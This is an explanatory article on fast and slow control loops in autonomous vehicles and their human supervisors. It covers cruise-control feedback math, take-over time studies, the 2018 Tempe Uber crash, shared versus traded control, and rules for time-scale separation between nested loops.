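# Fast and slow control loops in the human supervision of autonomous vehicles

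## What the inner and outer loops are

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft, rover or other craft that controls its own motion for at least part of a journey. Most still have a person responsible for them, either on board or in a distant control room. The vehicle senses and corrects its motion many times a second, while the person steps in every few minutes or hours, perhaps to choose a destination or answer a question about a blocked road. Engineers describe both activities as control loops. The automated one is the inner loop. The slower one is the outer loop, in which a person sets goals or limits for the automation. That person is the supervisor, whatever their job title.

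In a control loop, a sensor measures some quantity, and a controller compares the measurement with the desired value and acts on the difference. The action changes the quantity, and the sensor measures it again. Using a measured result to correct the next action is called feedback.

### A car holding its speed

Cruise control is the usual teaching example. Chrysler offered it on the Imperial in 1958, according to Caltech's *Cruise control*. The driver picks a speed, called the set point. The system subtracts the actual speed from the set point to get the error, then opens or closes the throttle to shrink it. An outside influence that pushes the speed off its set point is called a disturbance, and the main one is a change in the road's slope (Murray and Åström, 2019, *Cruise control*).

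Rowell (2008), in *Dynamics and Control II*, works out the mathematics for a simple car. Let the car have mass m and speed v, with a drag of B times its speed. Let r be the set point and F any outside force, such as the pull of a hill. The controller produces a driving force of K times the error. (Rowell has separate constants for the controller and the engine; K is their product.) Then

m · dv/dt + B · v = K · (r − v) + F

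K is the gain: how strongly the controller corrects for a given error. Collecting the terms in v shows that the car approaches a steady speed of (K · r + F) / (B + K), and that it does so with a time constant of

τ = m / (B + K)

After one time constant, the car has closed about 63% of the gap between its starting speed and its final speed. After four, less than 2% of the gap remains, and engineers commonly treat the loop as settled.

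Some made-up but plausible numbers help. Take a car of 1,500 kg with a drag of 50 newtons for each metre per second. With the pedal fixed and no feedback, its time constant is 30 seconds. A gain of 450 in the same units cuts that to 3 seconds, so a small change of speed is nearly complete after 12. A 3% climb, which would cost the car almost 9 m/s with the pedal fixed, now costs it about 0.9. There is a catch. On level ground, with the set point at 25 m/s, the car settles at 22.5, because this controller needs some error in order to push at all. Raising the gain to 1,450 brings the speed up to about 24.2 and the time constant down to 1 second. (Practical controllers usually remove the remainder by adding up the error over time and pushing harder for as long as any is left.)

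More gain always looks better in this model only because the controller acts instantly. If there is a delay between measurement and action, too high a gain can make the speed swing back and forth. This problem becomes serious when one of the controllers is a human.

### Loops inside loops

The equation does not include the source of r. In cruise control, r comes from a driver who watches the traffic and the speed limit and adjusts the setting when either changes. This is a second loop around the first, and its output is the first loop's set point.

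Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, propose the same arrangement for satellites, with software in both loops. In one of their examples, a motor turns solar panels towards whichever direction yields the most current. When the satellite passes into the Earth's shadow, no direction yields any, but the motor's controller would keep searching because its sensor measures only current. An outer loop that receives predictions of the shadow locks the panels in place and releases them when the light returns. The inner loop is working correctly but lacks information that the outer loop has. Baker et al. generalise that the inner loop's sensors measure the machine, while the outer loop's sensors measure the surroundings and how well the machine is operating in them.

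*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes three nested loops for controlling an unmanned aircraft. The innermost is guidance and motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight within aerodynamic limits. The next is navigation, which includes following waypoints, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera, and requires someone to interpret what the sensors show and decide what the aircraft should do next. A further loop checks that the aircraft's systems are healthy. Cummings and colleagues draw it as a dashed line because the operator attends to it only now and then, and will neglect it when busy.

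Cummings and colleagues hold that when an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. One reason is physical, since a stalled drone cannot follow a route, and a drone that has lost its route will not find what it was supposed to photograph. The other reason, which they discuss at greater length, is attention. Flying by hand takes up most of a person's mental capacity, and navigation and the mission have to share the rest. An operator who runs out of capacity, or who watches the camera when the aircraft needs flying, breaks the order of priority between the loops. Cummings and colleagues blame this for "numerous Predator crashes" (the Predator is an American military drone that then needed a crew of two), but they give no breakdown of the accidents, so the crashes serve more as an illustration than as proof.

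When software does the flying, it mostly removes the drain on the operator's attention for as long as the autopilot works. The physical dependence remains, because good mission planning cannot save an aircraft whose autopilot has failed. Every experiment that Cummings and colleagues reviewed on one person controlling several vehicles had automated the motion control loop, and they think an operator with many aircraft should only monitor the flying. Some organisations at the time still insisted that a human "fly" each aircraft, which Cummings and colleagues regarded as a cultural problem because the technology to automate the flying already existed.

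The dependence is also unequal. A drone can hold its height, and a car its lane, without new instructions, at least until the route runs out or something gets in the way. If the vehicle then has no usable instruction, it carries out a fallback manoeuvre by itself, such as stopping or pulling over.

### How fast each loop runs

*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) divides driving in much the same way, using three nested levels that driving researchers had long worked with. Steering and pedal work takes place over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and the choice of destination and route over minutes to hours. The boundaries between levels are not sharp, since detecting and responding to other road users is occasional on an empty country road and almost continuous in stop-and-go traffic.

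*4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, 2002) describes a control hierarchy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed for an Army research programme. The lowest level sends a new output to the actuators every 5 milliseconds and plans 50 milliseconds ahead. Each of the next few levels is about ten times slower and plans about ten times further ahead, and the top level plans for the next 24 hours. Engineers had more or less fully built the planning and control for only the lowest three levels on the test vehicles, and the slower levels were still only designs. The vehicles nonetheless regularly crossed more than a kilometre of rough ground without human help.

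The table below applies these figures to one robotaxi, a driverless car that carries passengers for hire. The first four periods are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because a commercial car may not run at the same rates as an Army vehicle. The rows marked "illustrative" contain round numbers that are not based on measurements.

| Task | Typical period | Agent responsible | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
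| Moving the steering, brake and motor actuators | 5 ms | On-board actuator controllers | Albus, military vehicle |
| Following a commanded speed and steering path | 50 ms | On-board motion controller | Albus, military vehicle |
| Finding a clear path for the next few seconds | 0.5 s | On-board path planner | Albus, military vehicle |
| Choosing a manoeuvre, such as a lane change | 5 s | On-board manoeuvre planner | Albus, design figure |
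| Choosing or changing the route | Minutes to hours | Routing software | Time band from Merat and colleagues |
| Answering a request for help | Minutes to hours between requests | Remote supervisor | Illustrative |
| Repositioning vehicles, or suspending service in a storm | An hour to a day | Fleet operations staff | Illustrative |

The period grows by a factor of about 17 million from the top row to the bottom. Designers choose the level at which human control begins. Albus provides an operator interface at every level, through which a person can override the automation or even drive by remote control. People have to act faster when they intervene at a lower level.

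### The supervisor's place

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the standard account of the human's role in such a system, which he called supervisory control. In the definition that Cummings and colleagues take from him, a human operator interacts intermittently with a computer, which passes the operator's commands to a process and returns feedback from it. A stricter version also requires the computer to close a loop through its own sensors and actuators. Remote assistance meets this requirement because the distant human answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control of its motion. Remote driving does not, since the human steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle directly.

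Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The supervisor makes small adjustments in quick succession while monitoring, takes longer to intervene and give a new instruction, and takes longest to apply lessons to later plans.

A separate set of terms, "in, on and out of the loop", describes whether the supervisor is paying attention at a given moment, but people have used these terms loosely. Merat and her co-authors report that even the specialists in their working group, who came from Europe, North America and Japan, began with fundamentally different ideas of what "the loop" was. Their eventual definitions depend on whether the person physically controls the vehicle and whether the person monitors the driving situation. Someone who does both is in the loop, and someone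 who monitors without physical control is on the loop. Anyone who fails to monitor is out of the loop, including a driver who has both hands on the wheel but is thinking about something else.

Monitoring here requires the person to understand the situation well enough to see how it will develop, not just look at it. Merat and colleagues also treat the three states as regions of a continuum, since a car may steer itself while the driver stays partly involved through the forces felt in the wheel.

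"Human on the loop" also has a wider sense, which covers any arrangement in which the automation acts by itself while a human watches, or waits for a call, and can redirect it. A remote supervisor who waits for calls from a fleet of robotaxis fits this description. But by the definitions of Merat and colleagues, the same person is out of the loop for any car they are not watching, and when that car calls they must first work out what is going on. The wider sense describes how the work is organised, so a system can fit it all day even if its supervisor is hardly ever on the loop in the narrower sense, which describes a person's state at a particular moment.

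### How the loops connect, and two kinds of mismatch

The inner and outer loops are coupled, meaning each depends on what the other sends it. The outer loop sends goals and limits down to the inner loop, which reports back where the vehicle is, what it is doing, and whether it can do what the supervisor wants. In the hierarchy Albus describes, each level sends commands to the one below and receives status reports from it.

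Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a street. The supervisor tells a robotaxi that it may cross the centre line to get past, at no more than 15 km/h. The car works out the steering and timing, then reports either that it has started or that the gap is too narrow. Without the report about the gap, the supervisor may keep repeating an instruction that the car cannot carry out.

Even with the right messages, the speeds of the two loops can be mismatched in two opposite ways. In the first, the outer loop acts too fast for the inner loop to settle. In the earlier example of a car with a time constant of 3 seconds, a supervisor who raises the set point and checks after 5 seconds will find that the car has made about 81% of the change. If they mistake the remaining 19% for a weak response and ask for more, the car will end up above the speed they wanted, and they will have to correct in the other direction.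 Time-scale separation prevents this by ensuring that the inner loop settles well before the outer loop changes its set point again. Stability analysis determines how wide the separation must be. A person who acts every few minutes will seldom upset a speed controller, but some inner tasks also take minutes, and a supervisor can easily reroute a robotaxi a second time while it is still looking for somewhere to turn round.

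In the second kind of mismatch, the outer loop acts too slowly to handle an event that the inner loop cannot resolve. For example, a robotaxi travelling at 15 m/s will reach an object 45 metres ahead in 3 seconds. If its software cannot identify the object, a remote supervisor who needs 10 seconds to understand the camera picture cannot help in time, however good their judgement.

In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had roughly 15 seconds to veto an engagement that the computer had selected. Cummings and colleagues point to confusing and often incorrect displays, poor training, and people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. The short time was therefore one of several problems, but it also gave operators little chance to discover that a display was wrong.

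Telling supervisors to respond faster may help with the second fault but will make the first worse. For the robotaxi, braking is often a better solution. It can stop within the 45 metres without braking very hard, and a human then has minutes instead of 3 seconds to respond, which is enough. This works only where stopping is safe. On a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, the vehicle has to be able to deal with the event by itself.

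## Dividing the driving task between machine and human

A designer can prevent many futile requests for human help by working out beforehand which decisions a person has time to make. To do this, the designer lists the decisions and estimates how much time is available for each one and how much a person would need.

### The procedure

The designer starts by listing the decisions the vehicle will have to make, rather than the situations it will meet, because one situation often contains several decisions with very different deadlines. When a lorry blocks the lane, the car must decide within seconds to brake, but it has minutes to decide how to get past.

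The second step is to estimate how long each decision can wait before someone gets hurt or the vehicle blocks the road. To prevent a collision, the vehicle has to start braking some time before the moment of impact. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view at a distance d, and the car is travelling at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop and covers the rest at full speed, so the time left for noticing and deciding is

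t = d / v − v / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 74 metres ahead has about 2.6 seconds before it must start braking to stop in time, assuming it can brake at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit of its tyres. At 10 m/s it has 6.8 seconds.

Third, the designer estimates how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The examples below assume that a remote supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice a call, 10 to understand the camera images, 5 to decide and 2 to enter an answer, a total of 20 seconds, excluding any delay on the radio link.

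Finally, the designer gives the person only decisions where the time available clearly exceeds the time needed. A small margin is not enough, because estimates of human response times are usually averages and some people take far longer. Research on drivers who take back control from an automated car gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be.

### How long drivers take to resume control

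In these studies, a driver sits in a car that drives itself until something goes wrong. At Level 2 automation, the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a take-over request, usually a sound or a message. Take-over time runs from the request, or from the event if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

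*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean take-over times reported in these studies averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This spread is between groups of drivers tested under different conditions. Take-over times also vary within a group, typically with a standard deviation of one or two seconds.

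The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people took when they were not hurried. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, and in experiments that compared a long warning with a short one, the long warning added 1.35 seconds on average. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster at their second take-over than at their first. This matters because many experiments test the same person repeatedly, while a driver on the road may be facing a take-over for the first time.

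The effect of traffic is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that the presence of traffic added about half a second to take-over time, and they suggest that drivers need to look around before acting. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links higher traffic volumes to shorter take-over times. Urgency might explain some of the conflict, if heavy traffic in some experiments also left drivers less time to respond.

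Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles and divide the warning a car gives into the driver's take-over time and a buffer in which to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. In ten studies that recommended a length of warning, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds, so the whole warning was a little over three times the take-over time. The recommended warnings may be too short, because in eight of the ten studies they were at least as long as the longest one tested, and the researchers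 might have preferred a longer one still. Liang and colleagues also argue that a warning can be too long, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

A driver who has touched the controls may still not understand the traffic. Researchers often treat the take-over as beginning when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. In a 2013 experiment that Liang and colleagues review, drivers with a 7-second warning reacted after 2.89 seconds on average but still had poor awareness of the situation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a quick reaction can even be a bad sign, because some drivers under time pressure brake or swerve violently.

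Newer studies try to measure this understanding separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment, with three traffic densities and three distracting tasks, that used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate what drivers understood and how much spare mental capacity they had. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a similar experiment at Delft University of Technology, in which drivers had to drop a memory task when the car was 7 seconds from a collision scene and afterwards rated how well they had taken over.

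*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses records of everyday driving, which avoids the artificial setting of a simulator. At Level 2, drivers often step in without a request, so there is no obvious point from which to time their response. The study works backwards from the moment the automation switched off to the driver's first action, but this cannot show when the driver first noticed the problem.

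### Five situations worked through

The next table applies the procedure to a robotaxi with a remote supervisor. The supervisor gets a decision only if the time available is at least three times the time needed, a rough rule borrowed from the take-over studies. For example, if an answer takes 20 seconds, at least a minute must be available.

The times for the pedestrian come from the Level 2 studies in the meta-analysis and from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. That row assumes a person in the driver's seat who is watching the road, since a remote supervisor would be even slower. All other times are assumed.

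| Situation | Decision | Time available | Time a human needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Brake or swerve | 2–4 s (sourced: NTSB) | 2.1 s on average (sourced: Zhang and colleagues) | Vehicle |
| Lane is blocked | Stop behind the obstacle | 5 s (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Vehicle |
| Lane is blocked | Cross the centre line to pass | 3 min (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Supervisor |
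| Traffic signal is dark | Stop at the line | 4 s (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Vehicle |
| Traffic signal is dark | Enter the junction | 30 s (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Unresolved |
| Police officer redirects traffic | Obey a raised hand | 3 s (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Vehicle |
| Police officer redirects traffic | Follow a wave onto the wrong side of the road | 10 s (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Unresolved |
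| District is flooded | Stop short of standing water | 4 s (assumed) | 20 s (assumed) | Vehicle |
| District is flooded | Withdraw all cars from the area | 20 min (assumed) | 5 min (assumed) | Supervisor |

In every situation, the vehicle makes the first decision, usually to stop. In the blocked lane and the flood, stopping or staying away then gives the supervisor plenty of time.

The two unresolved rows describe events that are too novel for the automation to handle and too quick for the human supervisor. The officer may want the car out of the way within 10 seconds, before the supervisor has understood the gesture. At the dark signal, the supervisor's average response is fast enough, but a slow one will leave the car blocking the road. A power cut can also darken many signals at once, as happened in San Francisco, and then calls may have to wait for a free supervisor.

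"Novel" here means novel to the software. A person on foot in the middle of a road is familiar to any human driver, but the software in the Tempe car could not predict it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a mapped route. A human operator sat behind the wheel, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

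| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Not given | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her as an unknown object |
| 4.2–2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
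| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | She is fully in the car's path, and a one-second hold on emergency braking begins |
| About 1 s | Not given | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The hold ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
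| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | 60 km/h | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed this way.

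Uber had built the one-second hold into the system because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The hold applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a rise in braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the hold, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when the hold began. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits when the hold ended, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the crash.

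Removing the hold alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, immediate braking would have reduced the speed at impact from 63 to about 57 km/h.

Volvo's own emergency braking system could brake harder, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations the slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

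The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The lower figure is the time from when the car came out of a curve, 74 metres away, minus the 2.1 seconds it needed to stop. This slightly underestimates the time available to react, because a car covers ground more slowly while braking, so the driver can start braking a little later. The formula above gives 2.6 seconds.

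Drivers in Level 2 studies, who are supposed to be watching the road, took 2.14 seconds on average to respond. An average attentive operator might have stopped just in time, but a somewhat slower one would not. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB regards such lapses of vigilance as typical of people who monitor reliable automation. Her distraction contributed to the crash, but Uber had also made her responsible for a decision with almost no time to spare. Under the procedure above, the vehicle should have made that decision.

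### Remedies for the middle band

Slowing down gives everyone more time. Halving the speed on the Tempe road would have raised the time available from 2.6 seconds to 6.8, a little over three times what an attentive driver needs on average but still far too little for a remote supervisor. Slowing down also does little for a pedestrian who steps out at close range. At 10 m/s, a vehicle has less than a second to begin braking for a person 15 metres ahead.

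Stopping earlier works better for decisions that can wait once the car has stopped. If a robotaxi detects police lights 150 metres ahead, it can call the supervisor and stop well short of the officer, where it might be able to wait a minute without obstructing anyone. However, this leads to more stops and more calls, many of them unnecessary, and supervisors may start to treat the calls as false alarms.

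In the pedestrian case, the software has to become more competent. After the crash, Uber changed its software to expect people to cross anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also phased out the one-second hold, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency system switched on. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied in detail. The dark signal is also a good candidate for a software fix, since many traffic codes require drivers to treat it as an all-way stop, and engineers can program that rule in advance.

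The last option is to restrict where and when the vehicle operates. This suits floods, because the supervisor can close a district before the cars reach the water. But a restriction has to exclude the situations that the software handles badly. Uber kept its Tempe tests below 72 km/h, off highways, and out of heavy rain and snow, but the car could still encounter people crossing between junctions. A restriction that prevented this would have excluded most city streets. When the software handles such a common situation badly, the developer has to fix the software before removing the person from the driver's seat. Until then, that person needs more time to react than the operator in Tempe had.

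### Sharing control or trading it

The procedure assigns each decision to either the vehicle or the human, but both can also work on the same task at once. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out its authors' ten-year debate about these two arrangements. In traded control, the human and the automation take turns. In shared control, they act at the same time on a task that either could do alone. The paper's main example of shared control is a steering wheel with a motor that nudges the driver towards the right path while the driver keeps steering. Some cars already have a basic form of this for lane keeping. A car can also combine shared steering with a cruise control that takes over the speed, which is traded control.

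Supporters of shared control want the driver to be steering already when the automation reaches its limits, so that there is no sudden handover and the driver is more likely to have followed what was happening. Some studies of pilots from the 1970s and 1980s support this idea. Merat and colleagues report that these studies found pilots who had left manual control were slower to notice changes in how an aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than those who had stayed at the controls. Supporters also hope that constant practice will keep drivers' skills from fading, although de Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skills.

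Opponents of shared control reply that it brings only small improvements over ordinary manual driving, and that traded control is the better way to improve road safety. Traded control includes automatic emergency braking, in which the machine takes control from the human when there is no time to wait. Handing over the driving also does not always make people less aware of the road. In some experiments, drivers who had a reason to stay attentive became more aware, perhaps because they no longer had to steer.

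The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A test of normal driving may show little benefit from shared control, but its supporters care most about the rare moments when the automation fails. De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that directly compared shared and traded control. They still agreed, as a compromise, that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

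Shared control requires someone to be at the controls all the time, so it is of little use to a supervisor who steps in every few minutes. A supervisor who drives a car remotely trades control with it, and take-over time is again a problem at each handover. Remote assistance avoids the handover, but the supervisor still has to understand the scene before answering.

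## Checking that the loops are far enough apart in speed

The two loops can still work badly together after the decisions are divided between them, because the outer loop may act before the inner loop has settled. A short calculation shows how much slower the outer loop has to be.

### Two loops and one lag

Take a small drone that has to move one metre sideways and hover there. Its outer loop measures the distance left to go and commands a speed in proportion to it:

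u = (r − x) / T

Here x is the drone's position, r is the target, u is the commanded speed and T is a time in seconds. A shorter T means a higher gain. With T = 2 s and one metre to go, the command is 0.5 m/s. If the drone reached the commanded speed instantly, T would be the time constant of the outer loop.

In reality, the drone's speed v takes time to catch up with the command. Suppose it does so with a lag τ:

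τ · dv/dt = u − v

Speed is the rate at which position changes, so v can be replaced by dx/dt. Putting the first equation into the second and multiplying by T gives

τT · d²x/dt² + T · dx/dt + x = r

This is also the equation of a weight on a spring with some friction. The first term is the weight's inertia, the second is the friction, and the third is the pull towards the resting point. With plenty of friction, the weight creeps to rest. With little friction, it swings past and comes back. Engineers describe the difference with the damping ratio ζ, which is 1 when there is just enough friction to prevent any overshoot. Course slides from the University of Illinois use the standard form of the equation, in which the three coefficients are 1/ω², 2ζ/ω and 1, where ω is the natural frequency. Matching the coefficients gives ω = 1/√(τT), and therefore

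ζ = ½ √(T/τ)

Whether the drone overshoots depends only on the ratio of the two times. If τ is 0.5 s and T is 2 s, ζ is 1 and the drone stops at the target without overshooting. If T is also 0.5 s, ζ is 0.5 and the drone overshoots by about 16 cm, because the command falls to zero only as the drone reaches the target, and the drone then needs time to stop.

The higher gain does not make the drone settle sooner, either. Once T is less than 4τ, the swings die away at a rate that depends only on τ. With a lag of 0.5 s, they shrink by 63% every second whether T is 1 s or 0.1 s. With a shorter T, the drone first reaches the target sooner but overshoots it by more.

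With a single lag, the swings always die out eventually. Most vehicles have more than one, because the motors take time to change their thrust and the airframe then takes time to gain speed. Putting two lags of τ in a row adds another term to the equation:

τ²T · d³x/dt³ + 2τT · d²x/dt² + T · dx/dt + x = r

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion is a standard check for whether the swings die out. For an equation like this with positive coefficients, it requires the product of the two middle coefficients to be greater than the product of the outer two. So 2τT² must be greater than τ²T, which means T must be greater than τ/2. With two lags of 0.5 s, the system becomes unstable when T falls below 0.25 s.

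If the drone swings once every 3.1 seconds, each of the two lags puts its speed an eighth of a cycle further behind the command, and its position is another quarter of a cycle behind its speed. With a total delay of half a cycle, a correction meant to pull the drone back takes effect when the drone is already on the other side, and pushes it further out. At T = 0.25 s, the correction is just strong enough to keep the swing going. With a shorter T, each swing is larger than the last.

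| Outer time constant T | Overshoot with one lag of 0.5 s | Overshoot with two lags of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | None | None |
| 2 s | None | 5% |
| 1.5 s | 0.4% | 12% |
| 1 s | 4% | 25% |
| 0.5 s | 16% | 54% |
| 0.25 s | 30% | Swings never die out |
| 0.2 s | 35% | Swings grow |

*Unlocking Stopped-Rotor Flight* (2025) applies the Routh–Hurwitz criterion to the nested loops of SPERO, an experimental unmanned aircraft. Lowering the outer loop's gains, which corresponds to a longer T here, increased the stability margins, while lowering the inner loop's main gains reduced them. The full condition was too complicated to use for choosing the gains, but it could confirm that a given set was stable.

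### The rule of four to ten

Chemical plants also nest one loop inside another, which engineers call cascade control. For example, a temperature controller may set the target for a flow controller. As a rule of thumb, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recommends that the outer loop's time constant be "4 (minimum) to 10 (preferable)" times the inner loop's. Of the textbooks it cites, one from 1981 recommends a ratio of at least 4, and two from 2005 and 2010 recommend at least 5. A 1955 source reports that loops begin to interact and resonate when the ratio is about 3 or less.

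Skogestad gives two reasons for the factor of 4. A loop has practically settled after four time constants, as in the cruise control example, and ζ reaches 1 when T is four times τ, as calculated above.

The warning about a ratio of 3 matters more when the inner loop has two lags. In the table, that ratio with one lag gives an overshoot of only 0.4%, but the same T with two lags gives 12%. Real loops usually have several small lags, and a designer who counts only the largest will think the loops are further apart than they are. If the designer adds the two lags together, the inner loop takes about 1 s and the rule requires a T of at least 4 s. This is enough, because the overshoot disappears at about 3.4 s.

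A ratio of 10 is preferable because the speeds change in use. Suppose a heavy payload doubles the drone's single lag from 0.5 to 1 second. With T = 2 s, the ratio drops to 2 and the overshoot is 4%, while with T = 5 s the ratio is still 5 and there is no overshoot. Designers should therefore time the inner loop in its worst condition, such as when the vehicle is fully loaded, on a wet road or running on a weak battery.

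When there are many layers, a wide ratio makes the slowest loop very slow. If the fastest loop takes 50 milliseconds and there are four more layers, the slowest takes 500 seconds at a ratio of 10, but 12.8 seconds at a ratio of 4. The Army vehicles that Albus describes were at the wide end, with a factor of ten between levels, although that factor refers to how often each level updates rather than how long it takes to settle.

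Other sources give similar numbers. In *Autopilot Design*, the slides that accompany their textbook on small unmanned aircraft, Beard and McLain (2012) make each loop at least 10 times slower than the one inside it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Five Rules* gives a factor of 5, and *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a range of 3 to 10. These are rules of thumb that probably go back to some of the same textbooks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A better reason to accept a minimum of about 4 is that anyone can derive it.

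### Treating the fast loop as settled

When the ratio is large, the designer can simplify the problem by pretending that the inner loop responds instantly. Setting τ to zero in the drone's equation leaves

T · dx/dt + x = r

and the drone now approaches its target like the car with cruise control, with no possibility of overshoot. Mathematicians call the method behind this singular perturbation. The small lag is a "perturbation" of the simpler system, and it is "singular" because setting it to zero removes a whole term and leaves a different kind of equation. In the general form that Bakker (2025), in *Time Scale Separation and Hierarchical Control with the Koopman Operator*, takes from a standard textbook, x stands for the slow quantities, y for the fast ones, and ε for a small number that expresses how much faster y is:

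dx/dt = f(x, y)
ε · dy/dt = g(x, y)

As ε approaches zero, the second equation becomes g(x, y) = 0, so y is always at the value where it would settle for the current x. In the rule of thumb, ε is the inverse of the speed ratio, so ratios of 4 and 10 correspond to ε values of 0.25 and 0.1.

The designer has to show that the error from the simplification is small enough. For the drone moving one metre, the simple equation is wrong by up to 14 cm when the ratio is 4 and up to 7 cm when it is 10. An error of this size may be acceptable in an open field but not beside a wall.

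A limit on the position error does not by itself prove that the system is stable. *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) studies a slow loop that keeps adjusting a physical system in search of its best operating point. The paper assumes that the system is already stable, either by itself or because of a fast controller. The combination may still be unstable if the search runs too fast, so the paper derives speed limits for several kinds of search. Staying within these limits guarantees stability, but a faster search may also be stable.

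Drone designers use the same method to separate position from attitude, the aircraft's tilt. A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, so its position loop commands a tilt and a much faster attitude loop carries it out. *Selective Sliding Mode Control Enhances Robustness of Aerial Robots Under Disturbances* (2026) gives a limit on the position error that equals the limit for perfect tilting plus a small amount for the imperfect tilt. This amount shrinks as the attitude loop improves. *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) covers several drones that plan their paths together. The error left by the attitude loop and the drones' influence on one another each use up part of the same stability margin, so an attitude loop that is good enough for a single drone may not be good enough for a group.

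A system that is stable in the long run can still swing wildly before it settles. Bakker simulated a slow oscillator connected to a fast one and estimated how much a disturbance might grow before dying away. The estimate was a factor of at least 3.5 without feedback between the two speeds and at least 7.8 with it. The system was invented and was close to instability in both cases, so these numbers don't apply to vehicles. But they show why it is worth checking how large a disturbance gets as well as whether it dies out.

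### Coordinating loops that are too close

Some vehicles cannot meet the required speed ratio between the loops, perhaps because an actuator is slow or the outer task is urgent. A designer can then build a model of the inner loop into the outer loop, so that the outer loop doesn't treat a slow response as a weak one.

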